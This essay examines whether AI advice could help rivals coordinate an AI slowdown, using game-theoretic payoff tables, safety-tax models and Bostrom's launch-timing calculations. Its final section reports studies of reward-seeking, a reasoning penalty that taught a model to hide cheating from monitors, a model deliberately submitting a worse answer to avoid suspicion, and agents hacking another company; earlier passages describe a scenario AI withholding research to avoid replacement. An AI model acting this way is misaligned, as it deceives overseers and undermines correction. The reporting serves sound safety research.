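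Such an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning the improved version. If it recognises the danger before it can align the improved version, it should hold off on improving itself. Salib thinks this order is likely, because roughly human intelligence is enough to see the problem, while alignment remains difficult even for humans. He predicts that progress will level off for a time near human ability, at least if the AI systems make the decision. He also thinks they could escape an arms race more easily than humans can, and cites research on how algorithms cooperate.

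Salib's argument supports the counter-reply less than it seems to, because the AI he describes is protecting itself. Once it could align a successor to its own goals, it would have no further reason to wait, and humans might be no safer. A commenter under Wei Dai's post mentions a case of this in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the coming years. In it, a system called Agent-4 learns to align AI to itself, and until then it holds back research that people could use to replace it. Wei Dai's condition excludes this case, since an aligned AI would be waiting on people's behalf.

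Another commenter expects AI to "breeze past" the level of ability at which it would advise delay, and complains that the plan avoids the hard alignment problem. The point about speed is serious, because a brief period of good advice might end before anyone acted on it. The complaint about avoidance is accurate but is a weak objection, because the plan is meant to avoid the hard problem until someone can solve it.

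### Two countries in a race

Carlsmith also thinks that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would use a good deal of capability restraint, especially as AI approached the power to transform the world. His best guess is that people in an ideally coordinated world would hold superintelligence back for several years while they learned to make it safe. Developers would have to meet a safety standard at every new level of capability, rather than pause once and then resume the race. The regime would also need a procedure for approving each next step, which he calls green-lighting. He is much less sure what rivals could manage in the real world.

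People often assume that rivals are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the version that supporters of racing have in mind. If neither power races, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. A power that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each power therefore does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 points rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). If this were the real situation, wisdom would achieve little without an enforceable agreement, because even two perfectly informed governments would race.

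Carlsmith argues that the danger of extinction can change the order of the payoffs. In his example, a country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and eventually 10% if neither rushes. He does not assign values to the outcomes, but simple ones show how the incentives work. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to a country, a world order it leads is worth 1, and one its rival leads is worth *v*. A shared order is worth the average, (1 + *v*)/2. If both rush, each is equally likely to be first. The last column gives the results for a country that values its rival's order at a fifth of its own.

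| What happens | Risk of extinction | Expected value | With *v* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 | 0.54 |
| You alone rush | 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 55% on average | (0.5 + 0.4*v*)/2 | 0.29 |
| You alone wait | 60% | 0.4*v* | 0.08 |

Each country does better by matching its rival. If the rival waits, waiting yields 0.54 and rushing 0.50, but if the rival rushes, waiting yields 0.08 and rushing 0.29. So once both are waiting or both are rushing, neither gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and must each decide whether to trust the others or go after a hare. Two countries that start out racing can keep racing, although each would be almost twice as well off if both waited.

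Waiting is stable only if 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 is greater than 0.5, so *v* must exceed 1/9. A government that thinks life under its rival is worth less than a ninth as much as life under its own leadership will rush even if it is certain that the rival will wait. If both governments think this, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

Even above that threshold, a government needs to be confident that its rival will wait. With *v* at 0.2, it gains only 0.04 by waiting if the rival also waits, but loses 0.21 by waiting if the rival rushes. It should therefore wait only if it thinks the rival is more than 84% likely to do the same. If each side valued the other's order at 0.5, perhaps because both had credibly promised to share the benefits, 46% would be enough. Governments can thus make restraint easier by making defeat less frightening, even if the technology and their knowledge of it stay the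 same.

False beliefs do more damage. Suppose one government believes the risk is 10% no matter who builds first or how fast. With *v* at 0.2, if its rival waits, it expects 0.90 from rushing and 0.54 from waiting. If its rival rushes, it expects 0.54 from rushing and 0.18 from waiting. It therefore rushes whatever its rival does, as it would for any *v* below 1. It also sees no gain from an agreement, since it expects 0.54 whether both wait or both rush. Carlsmith points out that such an actor makes matters worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would at least welcome a binding deal. The better-informed government, knowing its rival will rush, then rushes as well.

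If an adviser persuaded the mistaken government to accept Carlsmith's figures, it would become possible for both governments to wait, even though nobody had learned anything new about aligning AI. But they might still keep racing, because even with correct beliefs about the risk, neither would know what the other will do.

The real payoffs could make waiting more attractive. If both countries rush and finish, and their systems would fail for different reasons, two launches are more dangerous than one. If the failures are completely independent, humanity survives both launches one time in five (0.5 × 0.4). With *v* at 0.5, rushing against a rushing rival would then be worth 0.15, less than the 0.20 from standing aside, and waiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that being first may not bring domination and that a race could provoke a preventive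 war by a country that expects to lose, both of which lower the value of rushing alone. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that a country's conduct affects its opponent's.

### People who already see the danger

The main objection to the counter-reply, raised in the comments on Wei Dai's post, is that many people see the danger but cannot coordinate. The two-country example partly supports this, since accurate beliefs alone do not end the race. A second comment, on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, was meant to be encouraging but strengthens the objection. The commenter imagined asking GPT-6 whether to slow down. The imagined answer is that experts disagree dramatically about whether alignment is on track, so people should probably slow down unless they want to accept at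 least a 20% chance of disaster. The commenter argues that ordinary good reasoning is enough to reach this conclusion. But if such simple advice would be enough, a lack of advice is unlikely to be what keeps the race going.

However, the people who see the danger do not always make the decisions. In the example, one government's false belief is enough to make both governments rush, no matter how many of its citizens know better. A government that does see the danger may also not know whether its rival sees it. Advisers that both sides trusted could correct the mistaken government and give each side reason to think that the other had heard and believed the same warning. This reassurance could raise a government's confidence from, say, 60% to the 84% it needs.

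AI might also help rivals find terms they can all accept. *LLMs as Trusted Mediators* describes a language model that runs inside a sealed computing environment. Each party submits its true position, encrypted so that only the sealed environment can read it. A laboratory might say it would accept a limit on the size of training runs if its competitors did, as long as safety research was exempt. The model then reports either that a deal is possible, with the minimum conditions, or that none is. If there is no deal, the system deletes everything, and the parties learn only that their positions did not overlap enough. This would let a government explore a pause without showing weakness, but it would not make anyone keep the agreement afterwards.

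Keeping an agreement to wait is harder than making one. Anthropic writes that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is how a player in a stag hunt behaves. But Anthropic lacks a way to verify that the others have stopped, and it notes that companies can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos. Good advisers might help design checks, but someone with authority would still have to carry them out.

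The commenter who raised the objection thinks AI will eventually have much more influence over the world than today's worried humans do. But the commenter expects that AI systems which succeed in refusing to improve themselves will mostly do so by taking over first. Because they would not yet be decisively superintelligent, they could not safely show humans much mercy. This scenario doesn't support the counter-reply, which depends on AI gaining influence by giving advice that people find good.

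Developers could also corrupt the advice. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* warns that they will have an incentive to train away any concerns their models express about AI development. A commenter under Wei Dai's post worries that such training might work, leaving models biased against accurate estimates of the risk. Companies would then be selling advisers that never warn about AI development, even though those companies most need the warning. Goldhaber also fears that people will split between cautious and reassuring models, so that some groups hold back while others race ahead. He says this would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The result could be even worse if the reassured side saw nothing to gain from an agreement.

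The objection therefore shows that good advice would not be enough to produce a halt, but it is much weaker against the claim that trusted advice would make one more likely. Governments can fail to coordinate because they don't understand the risk or don't know each other's intentions, and advice can help with both.

### Whether slower means more careful

A different objection is that nobody has shown why going slower would produce more care. In the two-country example, nearly all the benefit of waiting comes from the assumption that it reduces the risk to 10%, which Carlsmith does not derive. With *v* at 0.2, joint waiting is stable only if the remaining risk is below about 17%. At 20%, it is worth 0.48, less than the 0.50 from rushing alone, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government could believe everything Carlsmith says about the danger of rushing and still rush because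 it doubted that anybody would use the extra time well.

Speed and carelessness are plausibly linked. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it, racing involves a willingness to sacrifice some safety for a competitive advantage. A laboratory that expects to lose its lead in eight months has a reason to skip a three-month test. Ending the race would remove that reason, but it wouldn't give the laboratory a better test or make anyone want to run it. A company slowed by a chip shortage might spend the year making its existing products cheaper.

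Some supporters of racing go further and hold that a slowdown would delay alignment research about as much as everything else. Researchers need powerful systems to study, since results from weaker ones may not carry over, and they hope that more capable AI will eventually do much of the research. If alignment advances only when capabilities do, waiting would delay the danger without reducing it. Carlsmith answers that alignment researchers should keep working on real AI systems during the delay and use AI to do as much of the research as they safely can. This assumes that existing systems are good enough to learn from.

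The objection is weaker against the counter-reply than against slowing down in general, because the counter-reply is about actors with good judgment. Such actors would see that a delay is pointless unless somebody uses it, so they would fund the tests and the research as well as hold back the next system. But the counter-reply then depends on these actors being wise enough to stop and also able to recognise which research is worth doing, and Yudkowsky and MIRI doubt that anyone can reliably do the latter.

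## How much a delay helps

The safety tax includes extra research, extra tests and any months in which a finished system sits idle, so a delay is one form of the tax. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises two ways of dealing with it that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes. People can try to reduce the tax, by making existing kinds of AI easier to align or by speeding up work on kinds that are already easier to align. They can also try to get developers to bear it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate.

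Reducing the alignment tax is mostly a technical job, while paying it takes judgment. The rejoinder is that nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence at all, so willingness to pay the tax doesn't matter. The reply is that part of the tax is research nobody has done yet, and a delay can give researchers time to do it. Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), a one-page map of the field, says strategy and policy work has two purposes, helping people pay the tax and helping them handle AI's effects on the world. In a comment on it, alignment researcher Rohin Shah says better coordination often serves both.

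### How the tax changes as AI improves

Owen Cotton-Barratt points out that the safety tax can change as a technology grows more powerful. His "safety tax function" gives how much people must have invested in safety, relative to capability, at each level of capability. If a laboratory has spent $10 billion on making its AI capable and needs to have spent $1 billion on making it safe, the tax at that point is 10%.

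Some safety problems are "once-and-done". Builders who learn to use fire-resistant materials can keep using them in much larger buildings, so the investment they need levels off. Other problems are ongoing. In computer security, each advance in the technology gives attackers new ways in, so defenders have to keep investing. Most real problems combine the two. Error-correcting codes, for instance, solve the problem of noisy signals but always make transmission slightly less efficient.

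Cotton-Barratt expects a typical safety tax to start low, because a weak technology needs few safeguards. The tax then rises to a peak while much of the safety research is still undone, and settles at a constant level once people have discovered everything important about the technology. The difficulty of coordinating depends mostly on how high the peak is. If safety never needs more than a thousandth of what goes into capability, people should manage fairly easily, but if it ever needs a thousand times as much, they will have to coordinate extremely well. A sudden peak is also harder to meet than a gradual one. Just after a large jump in capability, almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while, which amounts to a pause.

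For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems only about as good as humans at research and strategy would have few ways to threaten humanity's survival. They would struggle to build their own power base, and they would need enormous computing power to run a leading AI laboratory in secret. A system that tried to steer its own laboratory from within would have to keep deceiving people who were looking for deception.

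Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to have fallen again by the time AI is strongly superintelligent. Researchers would have a lot of practice aligning dangerous systems, a better general theory, and ways of building minds that think safely without much supervision. People would also understand the danger better and find it easier to agree to accept the tax.

In the period between, AI could do a large share of research but might do some kinds much better than others. Capabilities research has clearer measures of success, so developers may automate it sooner. Safety research may also require philosophical skill to recognise which directions are safer. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the imbalance could go the other way and isn't very confident in the overall picture.

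Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to fall after the peak because moderately superintelligent systems would probably work out much of the theory. This assumes that people get through the peak with AI they can trust. Anyone who expects a sharp left turn will doubt that the earlier practice carries over. But if he is roughly right about the peak, the timing of a delay matters as well as its length. A year's delay while systems are weak helps less, because the tax is low then anyway. He therefore wants people to prepare now to coordinate later, when the tax is high.

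### A model with invented numbers

A small model can show how much a delay might achieve. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that *t* years of alignment research at today's pace produce a good enough method. Let *D* be the number of years before somebody builds superintelligence, and *q* the chance that better judgment produces a delay of *d* years. Better judgment then raises the chance of success by

*q* × [*F*(*D* + *d*) − *F*(*D*)].

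The numbers below are invented. They describe a world with two years left, in which alignment is either moderately difficult or very hard.

| | No change | Research twice as fast | Three-year delay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of work at today's pace | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of success, moderate case | 30% | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Chance of success, hard case | 1% | 2% | 3% | 20% |

In the moderate case, doubling the speed of research adds 15 percentage points, the delay adds 20, and the two together add 35. In the hard case, faster research adds one point and the delay adds two, but together they add 19. Each adds little by itself because a hard problem needs many years of work before anything succeeds, and neither change alone provides enough.

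This helps explain why the two camps find each other's plans unimpressive. If alignment is hard, a researcher can be right that three more years would hardly help, and a campaigner for restraint can be right that doubling the research budget would hardly help. Both would be wrong to conclude that the other's plan has little value, because each plan makes the other much more effective.

The table assumes that the delay is certain. If better judgment has only a 5% chance of producing it, the gain falls from 20 points to one in the moderate case, and from two points to a tenth of a point in the hard case. With research at double speed, the same 5% chance adds 0.9 points in the hard case, nine times as much as before. So progress on alignment can make better judgment more valuable, even when it doesn't change the chance of a delay.

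The strict form of the rejoinder, that better judgment does nothing, is false in both cases as long as *q* is above zero. The marginal form, that it does little, looks much more plausible. The chance of a delay would have to reach 75% in the moderate case, and 50% in the hard case, to be worth as much as doubling the speed of research. These comparisons don't settle the priority form, because they leave out cost. Doubling the speed of alignment research might cost far more or far less than raising the chance of a delay by a few points.

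If *F* never rises, a delay doesn't increase the chance of success, however likely or long the delay is. Doubling the speed of research doesn't increase it either, so even the most pessimistic version of the rejoinder doesn't favour technical work. If *F* stays at zero, the only safe choice is never to build superintelligence, and people would need good judgment to make that choice and keep to it. Even a temporary delay would give everyone alive some more years.

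The model also assumes that research continues at today's pace during the delay, but that pace can change and can matter more than the delay's length. If *r* is the pace relative to today's, the chance of success after the delay is *F*(*D* + *rd*). At two-thirds of today's pace, a three-year delay yields two years' worth of work, and the gain falls to 15 points in the moderate case and one point in the hard case. If AI helped researchers work at about 2.7 times today's pace, the same delay would yield eight years' worth of work, and the gains would be 35 and 19 points.

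### Ways to use the time

The obvious use of a delay is to give human researchers more time to work on alignment. Carlsmith describes them as extremely scarce and slow, so he thinks relying on them would take a very large amount of time if alignment is hard, though he doesn't give a figure.

He prefers automated alignment research. Developers can run many copies of a system at once, and each can work faster than a person. He gives no figure for this either, but he thinks a delay of only a few years could achieve most if used this way. The rules of the delay would have to leave researchers enough computing power and access to sufficiently capable AI. But a system good enough to speed up alignment research may also be good enough to speed up the research that the delay is meant to stop.

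Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time very differently. They doubt that humans as they are now can solve alignment, and want to enhance human intelligence until some people are smarter than today's geniuses and can work on the problem. Carlsmith, who calls this "pause and enhance", expects most versions to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop a method of enhancement and use it to produce enhanced people, who would then need time to do the research. AI could speed up the biology, but the enhanced researchers would still be few and would think at the speed of biological brains. They might also seek power or have values that differ from everyone else's.

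Whole brain emulation, which means copying the working structure of a human brain into a computer, might be a faster route. An emulated researcher could run at high speed and in many copies, much as an AI can. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still quite far away, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a much larger effort could make a big difference. AI could help, but the work depends on slow biological experiments, and he expects it to take longer than building capable automated researchers. He also sees a possible middle course, in which discoveries about the brain help developers build AI that thinks in a more human way.

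In the model, *r* under enhancement stays near zero for at least ten years and then may become very large. A three-year delay would end before the enhanced researchers had started work. This helps explain Yudkowsky's scorn for short delays, since the only plan he trusts needs a long one. A three-year delay could help automated research, but only if AI systems can do that research well and safely. A planner who does not know how long governments can hold AI back therefore has reason to start with automated research and use anything left over for slower projects.

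People might also use the time to improve their institutions and their ability to reason together before deciding whether to build superintelligence at all. Carlsmith mentions this option but thinks giving up superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake. He also doubts it would work, because he expects any system of restraint to be too leaky to last.

### Whether research stalls without new models

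In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a slowdown would also hold back alignment research. She says a pause would break the trial-and-error feedback loop, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align pretty well.

As evidence, Belrose points to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they developed theories, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran experiments on toy systems. In her view, they achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas, including the comparison with evolution. She expects a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false speculations become orthodox because nobody can test them. She also thinks alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable.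 For example, training models on human ratings of their answers made them both better behaved and more useful.

*We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, takes nearly the opposite view of existing models. It argues that researchers can already learn a huge amount about alignment by studying them, and that even a modest increase in scale might produce something catastrophically dangerous. If so, the best time to stop and study may be before the next model. Frontier models have also improved a lot since 2023, so a pause now would leave researchers with systems far more capable than GPT-4.

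The historical comparison is weaker than it looks because researchers before 2020 had no general-purpose models to experiment on, whereas in a pause they would keep the ones they had. The failure of theoretical work in those years also doesn't show that today's experimental methods will succeed with superintelligence.

Another objection is that current training only teaches a model to play a nicer character, without making it adopt the goals its developers want. Belrose replies that to "internalize" a goal is to keep pursuing it in new situations. The question is then how training generalises, which she says researchers already know a fair bit about but should study more. This clarification is useful, but it leaves her close to Soares's question of whether good behaviour will carry over to situations that no test has covered. Experiments on a frozen set of models can answer part of that question,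 but they can't directly show what a much more capable system would do.

That remaining gap is the best part of her argument. It applies most strongly to a long freeze and less to the green-lighting Carlsmith has in mind, under which researchers would still get new systems to study, but more slowly.

The same arrangement would help with Belrose's worry about what happens when a pause ends. She assumes that governments would restrict AI software but let hardware keep improving. If the computing power that a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years, it will be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. When the pause ended, developers could suddenly train much stronger models, and researchers would have less time to catch mistakes. In the small model, if a three-year pause shortened the time afterwards by one year, the net gain would be two years, adding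 15 points in the moderate case and one point in the hard case.

### What waiting costs

Even a well-used delay has a downside, because people go on dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to measure this downside. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He argues that never building superintelligence is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for separate work.

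His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would let them live with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

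which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33%. These figures are about life expectancy and don't show that anyone should accept the gamble. Bostrom himself observes that few people would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death.

In the next version, waiting can make the launch safer because safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Bostrom calculates the delay that gives people alive today the longest expected life. Some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appear below.

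| Yearly cut in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

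These results follow from a simple rule. Let *P* be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, *m*₀ the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (2.5%) and *m*₁ the yearly chance afterwards (about 0.07%). Waiting is worthwhile as long as research reduces *P* by more than *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁ a year. People who die during the delay lose their chance of a very long life, but that chance was only 1 − *P*, so they lose less when a launch would be more dangerous.

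At an initial risk of 20%, the rule requires the risk to fall by about 1.9 percentage points a year. Research that cuts the risk by a tenth each year lowers it by about two points at first, which barely justifies waiting, so the best delay is eight months. At an initial risk of 50%, the required fall is 1.2 points a year and the same research lowers the risk by about five at first, so the best delay is more than nine years. The best delay is also short when progress is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work. With no progress, waiting makes sense only if the risk is above 97%, and then the best choice is never to launch, as in the small model when *F* never rises.

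Bostrom emphasises that most of the delays are modest, typically less than ten years. But some of the table's results support the case for restraint. Someone who puts the risk at 80% and expects research to cut it by a tenth each year should want to wait almost 14 years, even if they give no weight to future generations. Yudkowsky and Soares want an even longer delay, and Bostrom notes that the treaty they propose has no time limit.

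People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer for superintelligence, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. For someone who starts with a 50% risk and expects it to fall by 1% a year, discounting future years at 3% a year changes the best choice from no delay to a 29-year delay. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, no delay is best again. The old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, so no single date suits everybody.

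The timing of research also matters. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, a period of faster progress in which researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, developers reach AGI after five years. The risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, after which progress is slow. If the risk was 50% at the start, the best pause is about 16 months. If people could also choose when AGI arrived, they would do best to skip the five years and keep only the pause.

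This advice fits Cotton-Barratt's claim that the tax peaks late, and it accounts for Belrose's point about feedback. But it depends heavily on the windfall and on researchers being able to study the system before it becomes dangerous. In Bostrom's model, all the risk comes at a single launch. If an AI could escape or sabotage the research while its developers were still testing it, part of the risk would come before the pause had done any good. If Soares is right that behaviour before the sharp left turn reveals little about behaviour afterwards, the windfall might be small.

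Bostrom also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is but can test it. They would do best to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. In the five-year scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduce the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In a different scenario, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because developers no longer hold back systems that are probably safe. The tests in the model are crude. They can separate a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but usually cannot tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Bostrom adds that even good tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, which his model assumes they are.

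Critics have objected to the whole exercise. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complains that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and predicts that people will quote it in favour of speed anyway. Bostrom replies that considering only existing people is one part of a complicated moral question, and that he would not endorse it as a complete view. He also says the analysis doesn't imply support for any particular policy. That is a fair defence of the model, but it means the delays in the table can't serve as recommendations for humanity.

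### The break-even rate

Carlsmith puts more weight on future generations and is more favourable to waiting. He compares the misalignment risk that a year of delay removes with the other risks it adds. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, so he puts an individual's yearly risk of death at 0.75%. For civilisation, he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. This is roughly 10% a century, somewhat more than the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 6%.

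He concludes that even if a safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely, a delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts misalignment risk by at least 0.1 percentage points a year, for people who care mainly about humanity's survival, or 1 percentage point a year, for people who care mainly about those alive today. He thinks research could quite easily reduce the risk that fast for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

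Much of Carlsmith's disagreement with Bostrom is about the annual death rate, which Carlsmith thinks Bostrom sets significantly too high at 2.5%. Bostrom gets this figure by spreading deaths evenly over the average person's remaining 40 years, but most people alive today are not about to die, so fewer would die during a short delay than the figure implies. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75% instead of 2.5% in Bostrom's simple model lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. The realistic answer is somewhere between the two, because today's population would age and die at a higher rate as the delay went on.

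In the invented moderate case, a three-year delay raises the chance of success from 30% to 50%, or almost seven points a year, which is far above the break-even rate. In the hard case, the chance rises from 1% to 3%, or about 0.7 points a year. That is well above the break-even rate for civilisation but slightly below Carlsmith's 0.75% death rate, so the delay seems to leave people alive today worse off.

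Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching against the danger of waiting. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. In the hard case, the chance of a safe launch rises from 1% to 3% in three years, while only about 2% of people die. Those people lose very little by missing a launch that would have had a 99% chance of killing them. A delay can therefore be worthwhile even when it adds only two percentage points to the chance of success. A low *q* doesn't reverse this conclusion, because a delay that never happens causes no deaths, although the effort spent campaigning for it may be wasted.

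The balance could shift during a delay. Carlsmith worries most that the world might become more dangerous, for example because existing AI makes it easier to create biological weapons. If the yearly risk to civilisation rose from 0.1% to 1%, each further year of delay would have to produce up to ten times as much research progress to be justified. But safer kinds of AI might reduce other dangers while people waited, and superintelligence might not remove those dangers as quickly as the calculation assumes.

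These calculations also count against the strictest supporters of restraint. Carlsmith criticises those who would hold AI back even if the remaining misalignment risk were 1% or less, without asking how fast it was falling, and those who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety. Once researchers have solved the easier problems, another year might reduce misalignment risk by only 0.05 percentage points while exposing civilisation to twice that much risk from other sources. Binder likewise found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent from superintelligence.

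Binder's model implies that spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer, because people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should. Suppose a developer would refuse to launch at a 60% risk of catastrophe but would accept 30%. A new technique that halves the risk would lead the developer to launch instead of waiting, exposing everyone to a 30% risk that they would otherwise have avoided for the time being.

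## How tractable alignment looks

A delay helps only if alignment research makes progress in the meantime. Researchers published much evidence on this in 2025 and 2026, nearly all of it from language models that people can still supervise. Some of these studies give reasons for both worry and hope, because finding out exactly how training goes wrong is a step towards fixing it.

### Models that learn to please the grader

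Much of the training of today's leading models is reinforcement learning (RL). A model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever scored well. Its developers want it to learn the task, but it may instead learn to score well without doing the task.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking is getting a high score by doing something the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking is working out what will earn a high score and acting on it. A famous game-playing AI that made its boat spin in circles was reward hacking, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example when it could rig a coding test but refrains because it expects a grader to notice.

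That cautious coding model is harder for alignment researchers to catch because its record looks the same as that of a model that shares its developers' aims. It may have no reason to keep behaving well once nobody is grading it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell such models apart. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The team then gave both copies a coding task they could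 finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers rely more on the gap between the two rates than on either rate alone, because all the documents discuss honesty and may have made the models more honest in general.

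Two features of the design make the result more convincing. The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training because a capable model might disbelieve a grader's preference stated in the prompt, or recognise it as a test. They also always made the grader's preferences conflict with somebody else's, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style may reasonably guess that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leaders. On short coding tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

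Other tests used choices with no correct answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader during training, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that taught it to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

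But o3 is an old model, the public never used these versions of it, and the tests covered only coding. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was a training-course project, and Olmo may have had much less RL than o3, but it is some evidence that RL does not always produce reward-seeking.

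Bad habits can also come from stages of training other than RL. Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant traits in its Gemini models came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to copy example answers. The company did not extend this claim to other companies' models.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that removing bad examples from training data often works surprisingly poorly. The study looked at a model that was confused about the date and that resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. It had been trained on answers written by another model, the "teacher". Dropping certain prompts from the training data left both habits in place, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts removed them. The researchers still don't know which features of the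 data carried the habits across, but the finding suggests a practical method, because once developers have one well-behaved teacher, they can pass its behaviour on fairly easily.

### A penalty that taught silence

Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating and may be tempted to penalise any they find. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied such a penalty to the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any released model.

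During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably made the model mention cheating less.

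If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would become 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the model's reasoning would rise from about 11 to 46. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would see fewer cheats mentioned and might conclude that training was working.

Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The experiment leaves open whether developers could safely penalise the cheating itself if they detected it some other way.

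Other laboratories have found similar problems, and Højmark and colleagues collect several examples from 2026. An Anthropic model accessed answers it was not authorised to see, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an independent evaluator, found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts that METR also investigated OpenAI agents that had hacked another company, and that METR called the case a "misalignment incident".

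Some of these reports also show that researchers can detect things a model does not write down. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a monitor that reads the model's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training score fell, which is good evidence that the representation had been influencing what it did.

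### Forecasting what training will spread

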